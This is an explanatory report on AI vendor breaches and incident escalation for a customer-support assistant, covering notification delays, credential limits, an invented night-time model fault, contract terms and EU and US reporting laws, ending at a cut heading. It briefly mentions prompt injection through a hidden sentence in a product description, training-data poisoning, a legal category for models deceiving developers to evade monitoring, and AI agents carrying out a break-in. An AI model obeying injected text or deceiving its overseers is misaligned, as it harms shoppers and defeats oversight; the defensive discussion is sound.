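Several laws set deadlines for reporting a breach, and delays also matter because customers can do little until they hear of it. The first delay in this table runs from the vendor's discovery of the breach to its warning. Where details of the break-in at Fireworks are uncertain, the table gives both possibilities.

| Vendor and customer | Vendor discovered it | Customer heard | Delay | People affected heard |
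|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel and OpenAI | 9 November 2025 | First warning undated; data on 25 November | 16 days to receive the data | From about 26 November |
| Braintrust and its customers | 4 May 2026 | 5 May | 1 day | Depends on each customer |
| Hugging Face and its users | Earlier in the week of 16 July 2026 | 16 July | A few days | Same notice |
| Fireworks (probably) and Uber | 6 October 2026 | 9 October | 3 days | From 10 November, 32 days after Uber heard |
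| Fireworks and Notion: first warning | 6 or 24 October 2026 | 2 November | 27 or 9 days | See next row |
| Fireworks and Notion: customer data | 6 or 24 October 2026 | 6 November | 31 or 13 days | 9 November, 3 days after Notion heard |
| Fireworks and Cursor | 6 or 24 October 2026 | No published date | Unknown | From 30 October |

These figures leave out the time before a vendor detects an intruder, so a vendor that misses a breach for months but then tells its customers within an hour would score well. They also combine different kinds of warning. Mixpanel told OpenAI about its investigation before sending the data, so OpenAI may have known about it for part of the 16 days. The 32 days at Uber include the time spent identifying whose licences were in the storage area.

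A vendor that has lost keys should warn customers before it knows exactly who is affected, as Braintrust did. The same applies to lost chat transcripts, since people paste keys into chats. If only names and email addresses were lost, the vendor can take a little more time to identify the people affected, because they can do less with the warning.

Early notices also tended to understate the damage. Fireworks' October bulletin and its first message to Notion were both too narrow. Cursor's first notice listed one malicious version of the extension, 2.1.313, and its later account added 2.1.312. On 19 December 2025, OpenAI clarified that the Mixpanel breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, although it had already contacted them in November. A developer should assume that a breach may be wider than described in the first notice and check everything the vendor could have reached.

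The public bulletins are worth reading even for customers who receive no personal warning. The second break-in at Fireworks, on 24 October, came 15 days after the company's first bulletin. A customer who had read that bulletin and removed old datasets would have had less data at risk.

### Credentials that open little and expire soon

Uber and Cursor had each already limited their vendor's access. The credentials for Uber's storage gave access to nothing else at Uber, and Cursor's key let Fireworks read the records but not change them. Such limits protect everything outside the storage area, but not its contents.

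The support assistant's developer could go further with four measures:

- **Separate keys.** Each vendor gets its own key for each task. If one leaks, the developer can revoke it without interrupting the others, and unusual activity points to the vendor that lost it.
- **Small permissions.** A vendor that analyses yesterday's conversations gets access to yesterday's folder and cannot list the rest.
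- **Short lifetimes.** The developer's system issues a credential when a job starts, and it stops working an hour later. A thief who finds it in an old log cannot use it.
- **Spending limits.** If a monitoring vendor normally spends $20 a day on test questions, its key can stop working at $60. The key for live shoppers needs a much higher limit, or a busy sale could take the assistant offline.

Short expiry times limit the use of copied credentials, but an intruder who is still inside the vendor's systems can request new ones. The developer then has to cut off the vendor completely, so it should keep a list of every credential each vendor holds, with the names of people who can revoke it at any hour. Uber and Notion both disconnected quickly after their first warnings, but Notion also had to switch off a feature. Developers can run a drill to find out in advance what they would lose.

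Someone also has to check that the old credentials no longer work. A key that nobody revoked led to LiteLLM's second malicious release. Braintrust told customers to confirm that they had replaced their keys by checking the time stamp on each new one.

### Watching how a vendor uses its access

Delgado recommends alerts not only on failed logins but also on behaviour, such as valid credentials being used from a new location or to read an unusual amount of data. The storage was part of Uber's own cloud environment, so Uber did not have to depend on the vendor to watch for these signs.

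Suppose the support assistant's developer stores conversations for 30 days, and a vendor reads the 10,000 new ones every night. The storage area then contains 300,000 conversations. An alert that fires when the vendor's key has been used to read 20,000 conversations in one day would detect a thief before they had copied more than 7% of the total.

An alert alone would still be too slow. At five kilobytes each, all 300,000 conversations total 1.5 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes to copy over a 100-megabit connection. In Google's example from the first section, an engineer needs five minutes just to start work. A small program in front of the storage therefore has to enforce the limit automatically, refusing further requests after 20,000 conversations. If the vendor has a good reason to repeat an old analysis, it can phone to ask for a higher limit.

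A thief could stay under the limit by copying 5,000 conversations a night. Allowing access only from the vendor's usual internet addresses would stop that thief if the requests came from elsewhere. After its breach, Cursor expanded such restrictions across its service providers wherever it could. They are less useful when the attacker works from inside the vendor, as on Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, because the requests may come from an approved address. The developer needs both the limit and the address restriction, but even together they would miss a slow theft from the vendor's own machines.

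### Sending less data

A breach at a vendor cannot expose data the vendor never received or has already deleted. If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and the vendor keeps them for a year, one theft can expose 3.65 million conversations. Keeping them for 30 days reduces that to 300,000.

Old data adds to the risk. Most of Cursor's records dated from 2025, so by October 2026 they were at least nine months old. They were useful for training, but Cursor could have kept the full collection itself and given Fireworks only the part that each job needed. Some of the credentials in the records still worked when the attacker found them, and replacing them regularly might have made them useless by then.

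Developers can use software to scan records for credentials before sharing them, and Cursor has since extended such scanning to more of its internal data. Scanning works best on keys with a recognisable format and can miss a password written in an ordinary sentence. If the records contain 1,000 credentials and the scanner finds 99% of them, ten remain, and an attacker may need only one, so scanning should accompany deletion and regular replacement of keys.

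Notion reduced the harm by removing labels that identified the author or workspace from the transcripts of the vast majority of affected workspaces. Those transcripts also contained no results from tool calls. They could still include names or phone numbers that people had typed into the conversation. Notion could evidently still match transcripts to customers, since it offered customers their own data to review.

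Developers should also check which data a supplier's promise of "zero data retention" covers. Under such a promise, the supplier does not keep requests and answers after processing them. Fireworks applied this policy by default to its model-serving business and reported no evidence that live prompts or answers had leaked. However, transcripts that Notion had sent to Fireworks for classification jobs did leak. The promise may therefore cover a shopper's live question to the assistant but not the same question in a file that the developer uploads for analysis.

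### The supplier's own suppliers

The break-in of 23 October began at a company that Fireworks, not its customers, had chosen. A Fireworks customer would normally have no contract with that company and no access to its logs, so it could not have detected the break-in there. It could revoke only the access it had given to Fireworks.

When a developer asks each supplier for a list of the clouds and data centres it uses, the list should also cover any other company that stores or processes the developer's data, and the supplier should announce changes to the list. A supplier may leave out a company that hosts only research machines if it believes that no customer data goes there. The developer should therefore ask whether test and research machines can reach customer data, and why. If they can, the list should include the company that hosts them. A contract can also require the supplier to pass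 on warnings from its own suppliers, even before it knows which customers they affect.

Each company in the supply chain adds its own delay. If Notion's transcripts leaked in the second break-in, 17 days passed between the attack on the cloud company and Notion's message to its customers. Some of those customers are businesses that had to find out whose details were in the transcripts before they could warn anyone.

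## 2023 to 2026: how a supplier's failure is escalated

A supplier may warn a developer late or not at all, so the developer often has to respond using its own evidence. Several organisations have published response procedures since 2023, but none is aimed at a company like the support assistant's developer, which is accountable to customers but does not control its model. The developer therefore has to combine these procedures.

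### Five procedures for different readers

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for companies that supply the most capable hosted models, lists five things a supplier can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous: block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove features, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. Each of these can break a customer's product. For example, a supplier that cuts everyone's hourly requests to stop one group of attackers may cause an incident at the support assistant while resolving its own.

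*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the US government's general guide to responding to cyberattacks. It replaced a 2012 edition written when most incidents ended within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition spreads the work across the whole organisation and its contractors. It no longer explains how to carry out each step, because the details change too quickly.

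The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which the US Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) published in January 2025, focuses on how companies and the government can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wrote its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) for security teams. It includes sample playbooks for attacks such as the poisoning of training data, and a matrix of who is responsible for what.

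These documents define incidents differently. The guide by Nelson and colleagues covers only cybersecurity events, so it would not cover the assistant's wrong answers if the supplier had accidentally made its own model worse. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, counts malfunctions as incidents and bases its response on isolating the faulty component. NIST has since put malfunctions such as hallucinations in a separate group from attacks, and the first of its two planned projects deals with attacks. The Japanese approach suits a developer better, because a shopper who relies on a wrong answer loses her money whether or not an attack caused it.

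They also differ on who decides. Nelson and colleagues only suggest considering a lead for each incident, while O'Brien and colleagues want one clear owner for the whole process. They use an invented case to show why. Between 1 and 2 a.m., a model gives unrelated answers to 15% of requests, and the share doubles over the next hour. An automatic limit suspends access for most customers once 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone is tampering with requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down alone, as the playbook allows.

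The 3% limit is weaker than it looks, because only about a tenth of the bad answers in the case go straight to a person who could mark them. If the limit counts all answers, it can't take effect until 30% are bad, even if everyone who sees a bad answer marks it. A developer should do this calculation for its own limits before relying on them. The few essential customers whom the supplier exempted from the suspension kept getting bad answers until the shutdown.

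### The order of the steps

For the support assistant, a workable procedure has ten steps:

1. **Confirm the signal.** Repeat the test, or read some of the flagged replies.
2. **Assign a severity** based on the harm, even if the cause is unknown.
3. **Name one person in charge**, with the authority to switch features off.
4. **Save the evidence** before anyone changes a setting.
5. **Contain the harm.**
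6. **Find out whether the fault is the developer's or a supplier's.**
7. **Contact the supplier** if the evidence points there.
8. **Inform customers**, and authorities where the law requires it.
9. **Restore the normal service** in stages.
10. **Write the post-mortem.**

Finding the cause can take hours when a supplier is involved, and the assistant goes on misinforming shoppers in the meantime. Many engineers would look for the cause much earlier, which is reasonable when it takes two minutes. The steps also overlap. If an unauthorized person may have a supplier's key, one person should phone the supplier while another revokes the key.

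In addition to keeping request traces as evidence, Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving records of changes made after release, the safeguards in place and who approved what. Nelson and colleagues add a record of the responders' actions, which only authorised people should be able to read. Without that record, nobody may be able to tell later whether answers improved because the supplier repaired something or because an engineer changed a setting.

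Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on its data and the difficulty of recovery. They advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. The levels below are examples for the assistant.

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A shopper sees another shopper's address, or a stranger uses the developer's credentials | Wake the head of security and cut off the affected part within minutes |
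| High | Wrong answers that could cost shoppers money | Page the on-call engineer, contain within 30 minutes, tell retailers the same day |
| Medium | Slow replies, or many more requests for a person | Start work within one working day |
| Low | Shorter replies that are still correct | Make a note in the log |

Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI incidents have no standard classification. A supplier may therefore mean something quite different by "high" than the operator does, so a report to the supplier should describe the harm in words.

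### Five ways to contain the harm

| Measure | Faults it stops | Harm it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | A bad change to the developer's software or instructions, or a bad new model version if the old one is still available | Loses every fix made since, including security fixes |
| Failover | A fault at one supplier or host | Answers may differ, costs may rise, and another company receives shoppers' conversations |
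| Switch off a feature | A fault limited to one subject or tool | Some shoppers have to wait for staff |
| Revoke credentials | Use of a stolen key | Every program that still needs the key stops working |
| Take the whole service offline | Almost any continuing harm from the assistant | Every shopper loses the assistant, including those who were getting good answers |

Developers usually respond to their own faults by first returning to an earlier version, but this doesn't help if the supplier has changed the machines that run every version. Failover to a second model requires the developer to know roughly where the fault is, because the second model will probably give wrong answers too if the developer's instructions are wrong. Switching off a feature, replacing it with fixed text, or taking the assistant offline works whatever the cause, so these are the best choices in the first half hour.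 Switching off one feature does much less damage than taking the whole assistant offline.

Taking the whole assistant offline is right when it might be leaking personal data and nobody knows which part is responsible. A full shutdown is usually excessive when the assistant gives wrong answers on only one subject. If that subject is returns, and returns account for 30% of questions, a shutdown also blocks the other 70% for no benefit.

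O'Brien and colleagues describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line. Amazon has adopted the idea in customer service, letting support agents withdraw a product after reports of defects. The assistant's developer could let any support worker switch off answers on one subject, while only the incident lead can take the whole assistant offline. A mistaken switch-off causes some delay, but that is a smaller problem than having to wake a manager.

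Nelson and colleagues also suggest deciding how long each measure may last, for example hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. Without an end date, a workaround can become permanent and hide a second fault, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. They suggest authorising service providers to contain some incidents on a customer's behalf. The developer could let its model supplier suspend a key suddenly used from hundreds of addresses, provided the supplier phones straight afterwards.

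### One night at the support assistant

In this invented case, the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day. At night it handles only about 170 an hour, 50 of them about returns. The hosted model's answers start to get worse at 1:40 a.m.

At 2:00 a.m., the hourly probe detects that the model has changed, and a repeat five minutes later gives the same result. A change alone is not an incident, so the script alerts no one and starts running the private test set of 1,000 questions.

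**2:25.** The test score is 84%, down from the usual 92%, and the script pages the on-call engineer. Nearly all the new mistakes concern returns. The filter that checks returns periods normally blocks five replies a day, but it has blocked nine or ten since 1:40. The engineer reads the blocked replies and finds that they offer shoppers 60 days instead of 30. The supplier's status page shows no fault.

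At 2:40, the engineer rates the incident as high and takes charge, as the developer's plan allows. The engineer suspends the automatic deletion of traces and saves copies of the current instructions, settings and component inventory.

At 2:50, the engineer replaces the assistant's answers about returns with fixed text that each retailer has approved. Shoppers with unusual questions must now wait for staff, but the wrong answers stop 25 minutes after the page.

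At 3:00, the engineer starts looking for the cause by resending 100 questions about returns that the assistant answered correctly the previous afternoon, with the same instructions and help-page passages. This time 31 answers are wrong. The engineer then sends the same 100 requests to the same model on a cloud host, and one answer is wrong.

The second test is essential because the engineer chose 100 questions that had all been answered correctly the day before, so a few would probably go wrong on a repeat even if nothing had changed. The cloud host is tested on the same questions, with the same disadvantage, and still gets far more right. By the formula used earlier for test sets, the difference has a z of about 5.8, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

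| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own change | A release or edit shortly before 1:40, and correct answers from the previous build | No change since Monday, and the previous build is wrong as often |
| An outdated help page or a failed search | Traces with an old passage or none | Traces with the current page, which gives 30 days |
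| The routing library | Correct answers when requests bypass it | Requests sent directly are wrong as often |
| Attempts to manipulate the assistant | Odd wording, or many questions from a few accounts | Ordinary questions from many shoppers |
| The supplier's service | Correct answers from the same model elsewhere | One wrong answer in 100 on the cloud host, 31 on the supplier's service |

The developer can run all of these checks without the supplier's help. They don't show what went wrong inside the supplier's service, but the developer can protect shoppers without knowing that. If the cloud host had given the same wrong answers, the supplier might have changed the model everywhere, and moving to that host wouldn't have fixed them.

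**3:45.** The engineer phones the supplier's urgent line, sends a written report, and emails each retailer:

> Between about 1:40 and 2:50 this morning, the assistant told some shoppers that they had 60 days to return goods. We have replaced its answers on returns with the text you approved. We do not yet know the cause. We are checking every conversation about returns from that period and will send you the affected ones by 8:00.

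The message covers what went wrong, what the developer has done, and when the retailer will hear more. It does not mention the supplier, because the evidence is strong but unconfirmed and a retraction would damage trust more than a few hours of silence. If a retailer asks, the developer should say that it suspects an outside service. "We do not yet know" is also better than "a minor issue", which the developer might have to correct by morning.

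The traces show no sign of a break-in or a leak of personal data. If they did, the engineer would wake the head of security and the privacy officer at once, because legal deadlines for reporting might already be running.

At 4:00, the supplier has not replied, and its status page still shows no fault. The developer could wait, since the fixed text has stopped the known harm, but from 9 a.m. the assistant will receive about 800 conversations an hour, 240 of them about returns, and staff cannot answer everything the fixed text leaves out. The model may also be making mistakes on subjects the test set barely covers. If the developer restored the faulty answers to relieve its staff, about 72 an hour would be wrong, and a filter that catches 80% would miss about 14 of those.

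Moving to the cloud host is easy to reverse. The developer has tested that host with real traffic and reserved enough capacity for the daytime, and the retailers have agreed to its use. The engineer moves 10% of conversations at 4:00 and the rest at 4:30. The assistant then scores 92% on the test set, with no wrong returns periods, and resumes answering questions about returns at 5:15. If the only substitute had been an untested model, keeping the fixed text and waiting would have been better.

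A developer should generally act before the supplier confirms a fault if the action is easy to undo or works whatever the cause. Ending the contract or publicly blaming the supplier can wait for confirmation. The main exception is a stolen key, which the developer should revoke immediately even though revocation cannot be undone.

By **8:00**, staff have read all 58 or so conversations about returns from those 70 minutes. About 18 replies were wrong. The filter blocked 14, and four reached shoppers. The developer sends the conversations containing those four to the retailers, who decide whether to honour the 60-day return period.

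**9:20.** The supplier uses the request identifiers in the report to trace the fault to a software update on some of its servers. It changes its status page at 9:45, almost seven hours after the fixed text appeared.

The next day, the supplier says it has repaired the fault. The developer runs the test set on the supplier's service twice, sends 5% of conversations back to the service for a day, and then sends back the rest. The engineer declares the incident over only when the criteria in the plan are met, such as two normal test scores and a normal number of blocked replies.

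The post-mortem follows within a week. The supplier's update caused the wrong answers, but four of them reached shoppers because the filter checked only for periods given in days, and those replies said "two months". O'Brien and colleagues recommend asking why earlier risk assessments missed the cause, which here reveals a fault the developer can repair itself. Each repair in the post-mortem needs a named person and a date. Nelson and colleagues add that lessons should often be shared before recovery is complete, so the engineer should tell colleagues about the gap in the filter that morning.

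### What to send the supplier

A support ticket that reads "the model got worse last night" is hard to distinguish from the complaints a large supplier receives every day. Anthropic had that difficulty during the Claude faults of 2025. The engineer's report at 3:45 should contain:

- the model name in the request and the one in the reply, with the region and settings
- the identifiers and times of several bad replies, with the time zone
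- the last time the model was known to work
- one short example that reproduces the fault, without any shopper's personal data
- how often it occurs, here 31 times in 100, and the result on the cloud host
- the causes the developer has ruled out, and how
- the effect on shoppers, and a phone number that somebody will answer

The phone number is useful because a supplier may need to reach its customers at any hour for facts that only they have. In the hypothetical case by O'Brien and colleagues, the security team confirms the tampering by asking a few customers whether they sent certain requests.

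Some flaws affect more than one supplier. If a hidden sentence in a product description makes the assistant ignore its instructions, and the same sentence works on three companies' models, a report to only one supplier leaves the other two exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies for flaws in general-purpose AI. Reports should follow a standard format, and the researchers who submit them should follow rules of conduct. Suppliers should run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and should promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow those rules. Shared infrastructure should pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

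The legal promise matters to developers as well as researchers, because some suppliers' terms restrict benchmarking. A developer may hesitate to send test results to a supplier if running the tests seems to have broken its contract.

Passing reports between suppliers is the hardest of the three. Software security already has a process for this, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which affected companies learn of a flaw before the public and have time to fix it. O'Brien and colleagues note that AI companies might have to discuss defences with their competitors, which they think may require outside incentives such as regulation. Until AI suppliers have such a process, the developer should report the hidden sentence to all three suppliers itself and keep the working example out of public forums. If one supplier's servers cause a wrong returns period, the developer does not need to report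 it to the other suppliers.

### Contract terms that make escalation work

The engineer's night went well partly because of arrangements made months earlier. FPF's *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity*, an article from the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that about 30% of cybersecurity breaches in 2025 originated with third parties, double the share two years earlier. It recommends updating the notification requirements and audit rights in vendor contracts. Nelson and colleagues want contracts to define how responsibilities are divided, how information flows and who may act for whom. For the assistant's developer, the most important terms are these:

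- **Notice period.** The supplier reports a suspected incident within, say, 24 hours. If the period starts only at confirmation, an investigation can delay the notice for weeks, and the vendor breaches of 2025 and 2026 show that such delays happen.
- **Named contacts.** Each side gives the other a phone number that someone answers at night, and both test it twice a year.
- **Log access.** The supplier keeps its records for at least 30 days, searches them by request identifier when asked, and shows the developer every use of its credentials.
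- **Information-sharing.** The contract sets out what the supplier may tell its other customers about an incident. An anonymised warning could help them without identifying the developer.
- **Exit rights.** The developer can leave without penalty after repeated failures, take its data with it, and get written confirmation that the supplier has deleted its copies.

Suppliers have one good reason to resist strict uptime guarantees, which is that they could feel pressed to put a dangerous model back into service. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend exceptions for emergencies. The developer can accept such an exception if it is narrow and requires the supplier to give immediate notice. An undefined exception for any "safety reason" would make the guarantee nearly worthless.

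Credits for missed targets are a weak substitute for the other terms. A developer that pays $3,000 a month and receives a 10% credit after a bad outage gets $300, which may not cover one engineer's pay for the night. Notice and log access are more useful because they shorten the incident.

A small developer will probably get few of these terms, since large suppliers mostly offer standard contracts. It may also learn of a failure late. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that suppliers warn safety-critical customers first, and that a public announcement, an email and a website update may be enough for individual subscribers. A small company with an ordinary account could easily be treated as an individual subscriber.

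The customer can still compare suppliers' standard terms before choosing one, or buy the same model through a cloud host whose contract has better notice and support terms. It can pay monthly instead of committing for a year, so that it can leave even if the contract grants no special right to do so. Keeping its own traces and a tested substitute makes it less dependent on the supplier's logs and goodwill.

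If the model supplier promises notice of a breach within 72 hours, the developer can promise to tell retailers within 24 hours of learning of the breach, but not within 24 hours of the breach itself. Before retailers sign, the developer should tell them that the supplier may take three days to report a breach.

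## 2024 to 2026: what the law requires when a supplier fails

Some notice duties do not depend on the contract. When shoppers' personal data leaks, laws in the EU and the US require companies to report it whatever they have agreed with each other. Few laws cover a hosted model that starts giving worse answers, and most of the EU rules that come closest do not apply yet. This was the position in December 2026:

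| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU privacy law) | Companies that use personal data or handle it for others | A personal data breach | 72 hours to the authority | Yes |
| DORA (EU finance law) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after rating it as major, normally within 24 hours of noticing it | Yes |
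| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | An exploited flaw or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a first warning | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: component checks | The same makers | Using someone else's component | Continuous | No, from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: most capable models | Their suppliers | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
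| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Developers, deployers and suppliers | Sale or use of the system; a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days for incident reports | Mostly not, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Companies that train frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large companies that train frontier models | The same | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |
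| US state breach laws | Companies that own or hold certain personal data | Theft of that data | 30 days in California and New York | Yes |

### The AI Act and its high-risk systems

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The customer-support assistant is not high-risk. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the main requirement for a chatbot is that people are told they are talking to a machine. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

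If a retailer adapts the assistant to screen job applicants, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a developer. The assistant's original developer then has to supply documentation and explain known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that the assistant is not to be changed into a high-risk system. The developer should include that restriction in its terms.

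Suppose the same company also sells a tool that ranks job applicants, built on the same hosted model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 25* will require the company and each supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply. The article does not mention incident notices, but the company will have to report serious incidents within days. It cannot do that if a supplier waits a month to tell it about a problem, so the agreement should set a deadline for suppliers to notify the company of incidents.

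Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components do not need such an agreement. This is sensible for a library like redis-py, whose maintainers could not sign a contract with every user. Recital 89 of the EU AI Act only encourages these suppliers to document their work. The developer who uses a component must still comply, even if its supplier does not help.

General-purpose AI models fall outside the exception even when their licence is open. A company that publishes such a model may have thousands of users it has never dealt with, and Article 25 does not specify how each of them would get a written agreement. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines.

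An employer that uses the ranking tool is a deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to monitor the tool according to the developer's instructions. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the developer first, then any importer or distributor, and the authorities. If it has reason to think the tool poses a serious risk even when used correctly, it must also stop using the tool. It must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A few weeks may therefore be too soon to delete conversation text from a high-risk system.

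Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written monitoring plan. The Act contains no thresholds or test schedules. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan, but now has to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, argues that the law is ahead of the technology, because NIST's report on monitoring found no validated methods or agreed metrics. This complaint is fair for drift in general but weaker for the ranking tool, because its developer can submit the same applications every week with only the names changed and compare the rankings.

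### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. Sidhu and colleagues quote four kinds: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough. Near misses do not count, so a developer does not have to report a discriminatory ranking that it catches before an employer sees it.

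The European Commission's *Article 73* sets three maximum periods, counted from the day the company becomes aware of the incident:

- **2 days** for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for any other serious incident

The sooner the developer establishes a likely link between its system and the harm, the sooner it has to report. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. During its investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Switching the ranking tool off should be safe, but rewriting its instructions to see whether the fault disappears may not be, so the engineer should run that experiment on a copy.

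Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models have had their own reporting duty since August 2025. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A code of practice for these suppliers sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that suppliers who sign the code must give downstream developers a clear channel for reporting incidents. The support assistant's developer can use that channel but may never see the supplier's own reports, which go to regulators.

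### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also strengthened Article 25 by adding AI models to the list of supplies that need a written agreement and by allowing fines for companies that fail to make one. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

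The postponement clearly covers Articles 25 and 26. It is less clear whether it covers Articles 72 and 73, because the Omnibus postponed only three sections of Chapter III and these articles are in Chapter IX. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, concludes that monitoring and incident reporting have been compulsory for high-risk AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same starting date.

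They are right about the date, but it has probably had little practical effect so far. The postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launched a ranking tool in December 2026 therefore probably has no incident to report under the AI Act yet. A company whose medical AI has seriously injured a patient should consult a lawyer before relying on this argument, and medical device law has separate reporting duties.

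### Software flaws, banks and personal data

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, a date the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change, and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. It must also inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, which include the introduction of malicious code. A company that shipped a desktop program containing the malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026 would probably have had to send its first warning within 24 hours of finding out.

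From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to check that third-party components, including free ones, do not weaken their product's security. They will also need an inventory of components that covers at least the packages they use directly. If they find a flaw in a component, they will have to report it to its maintainer and share any fix they have written. In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily reported a flaw in redis-py and shared its fix.

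The support assistant is purely an online service that runs in a browser, so this law probably doesn't cover it. If its developer releases a phone app for retailers' staff, the law covers the app and any of the developer's own servers that the app needs to work.

DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 28 makes a firm "fully responsible" at all times for meeting its obligations, even when it has outsourced the technology. The firm's contracts must require the supplier to help during an incident, either free or at a price fixed in advance. For important functions, the firm also needs an exit plan and the right to inspect the supplier. If a bank wants to buy the support assistant, it will insist on these terms. The developer should then demand similar terms from its model supplier before signing, or it will be promising help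 it cannot deliver.

The GDPR's rules on reporting breaches are the most relevant to the assistant. The retailer normally decides why and how shoppers' data is used, which makes it the controller. The developer is a processor because it handles the data on the retailer's behalf, and the log vendor is the developer's sub-processor. Processors must report a personal data breach to the controller without undue delay. The controller has 72 hours to notify the privacy authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The developer remains liable to the retailer for the log vendor's failures.

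A breach under the GDPR includes any accidental disclosure of personal data caused by a security failure, so a caching bug that shows one customer's details to another counts as a breach.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The support assistant's developer has trained nothing of the kind. Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, which in plainer words are:

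- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
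- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Most supplier failures fall well outside the law's categories of incident. Claude's faults in 2025 produced bad answers, and the LiteLLM malware stole credentials. The intruders at Fireworks accessed some customers' unfinished model weights, but nobody has reported a death or injury as a result, and few customers train models of frontier size. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest to classify because AI agents carried it out. The third category still requires a death or injury, and the fourth depends on whom the agents deceived and what the test was designed to provoke.

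SB 53's narrow definition of an incident suits a law about catastrophes, since a state emergency office that received reports of every model outage would soon stop reading them. But companies that build on these models should not expect warnings under the law. The state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues report that its final version uses California's definition in place of an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. New York will give companies 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California.

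State breach-notice laws are much more relevant to the developer's suppliers. A company that holds personal data for somebody else generally has to tell the data's owner immediately after discovering a breach. In California, the owner then has 30 days from discovery or notification to tell the people affected, though it may take longer if police request a delay or if it needs time to work out the extent of the breach. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the owner must also send the attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying them.

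Uber began notifying people 32 days after its provider's warning in October 2026 and 28 days after it established that the intruder had accessed personal information. For any Californians among them, whether Uber met the basic 30-day limit could depend on whether the warning or the later finding counts as discovery.

### A theft at the log vendor

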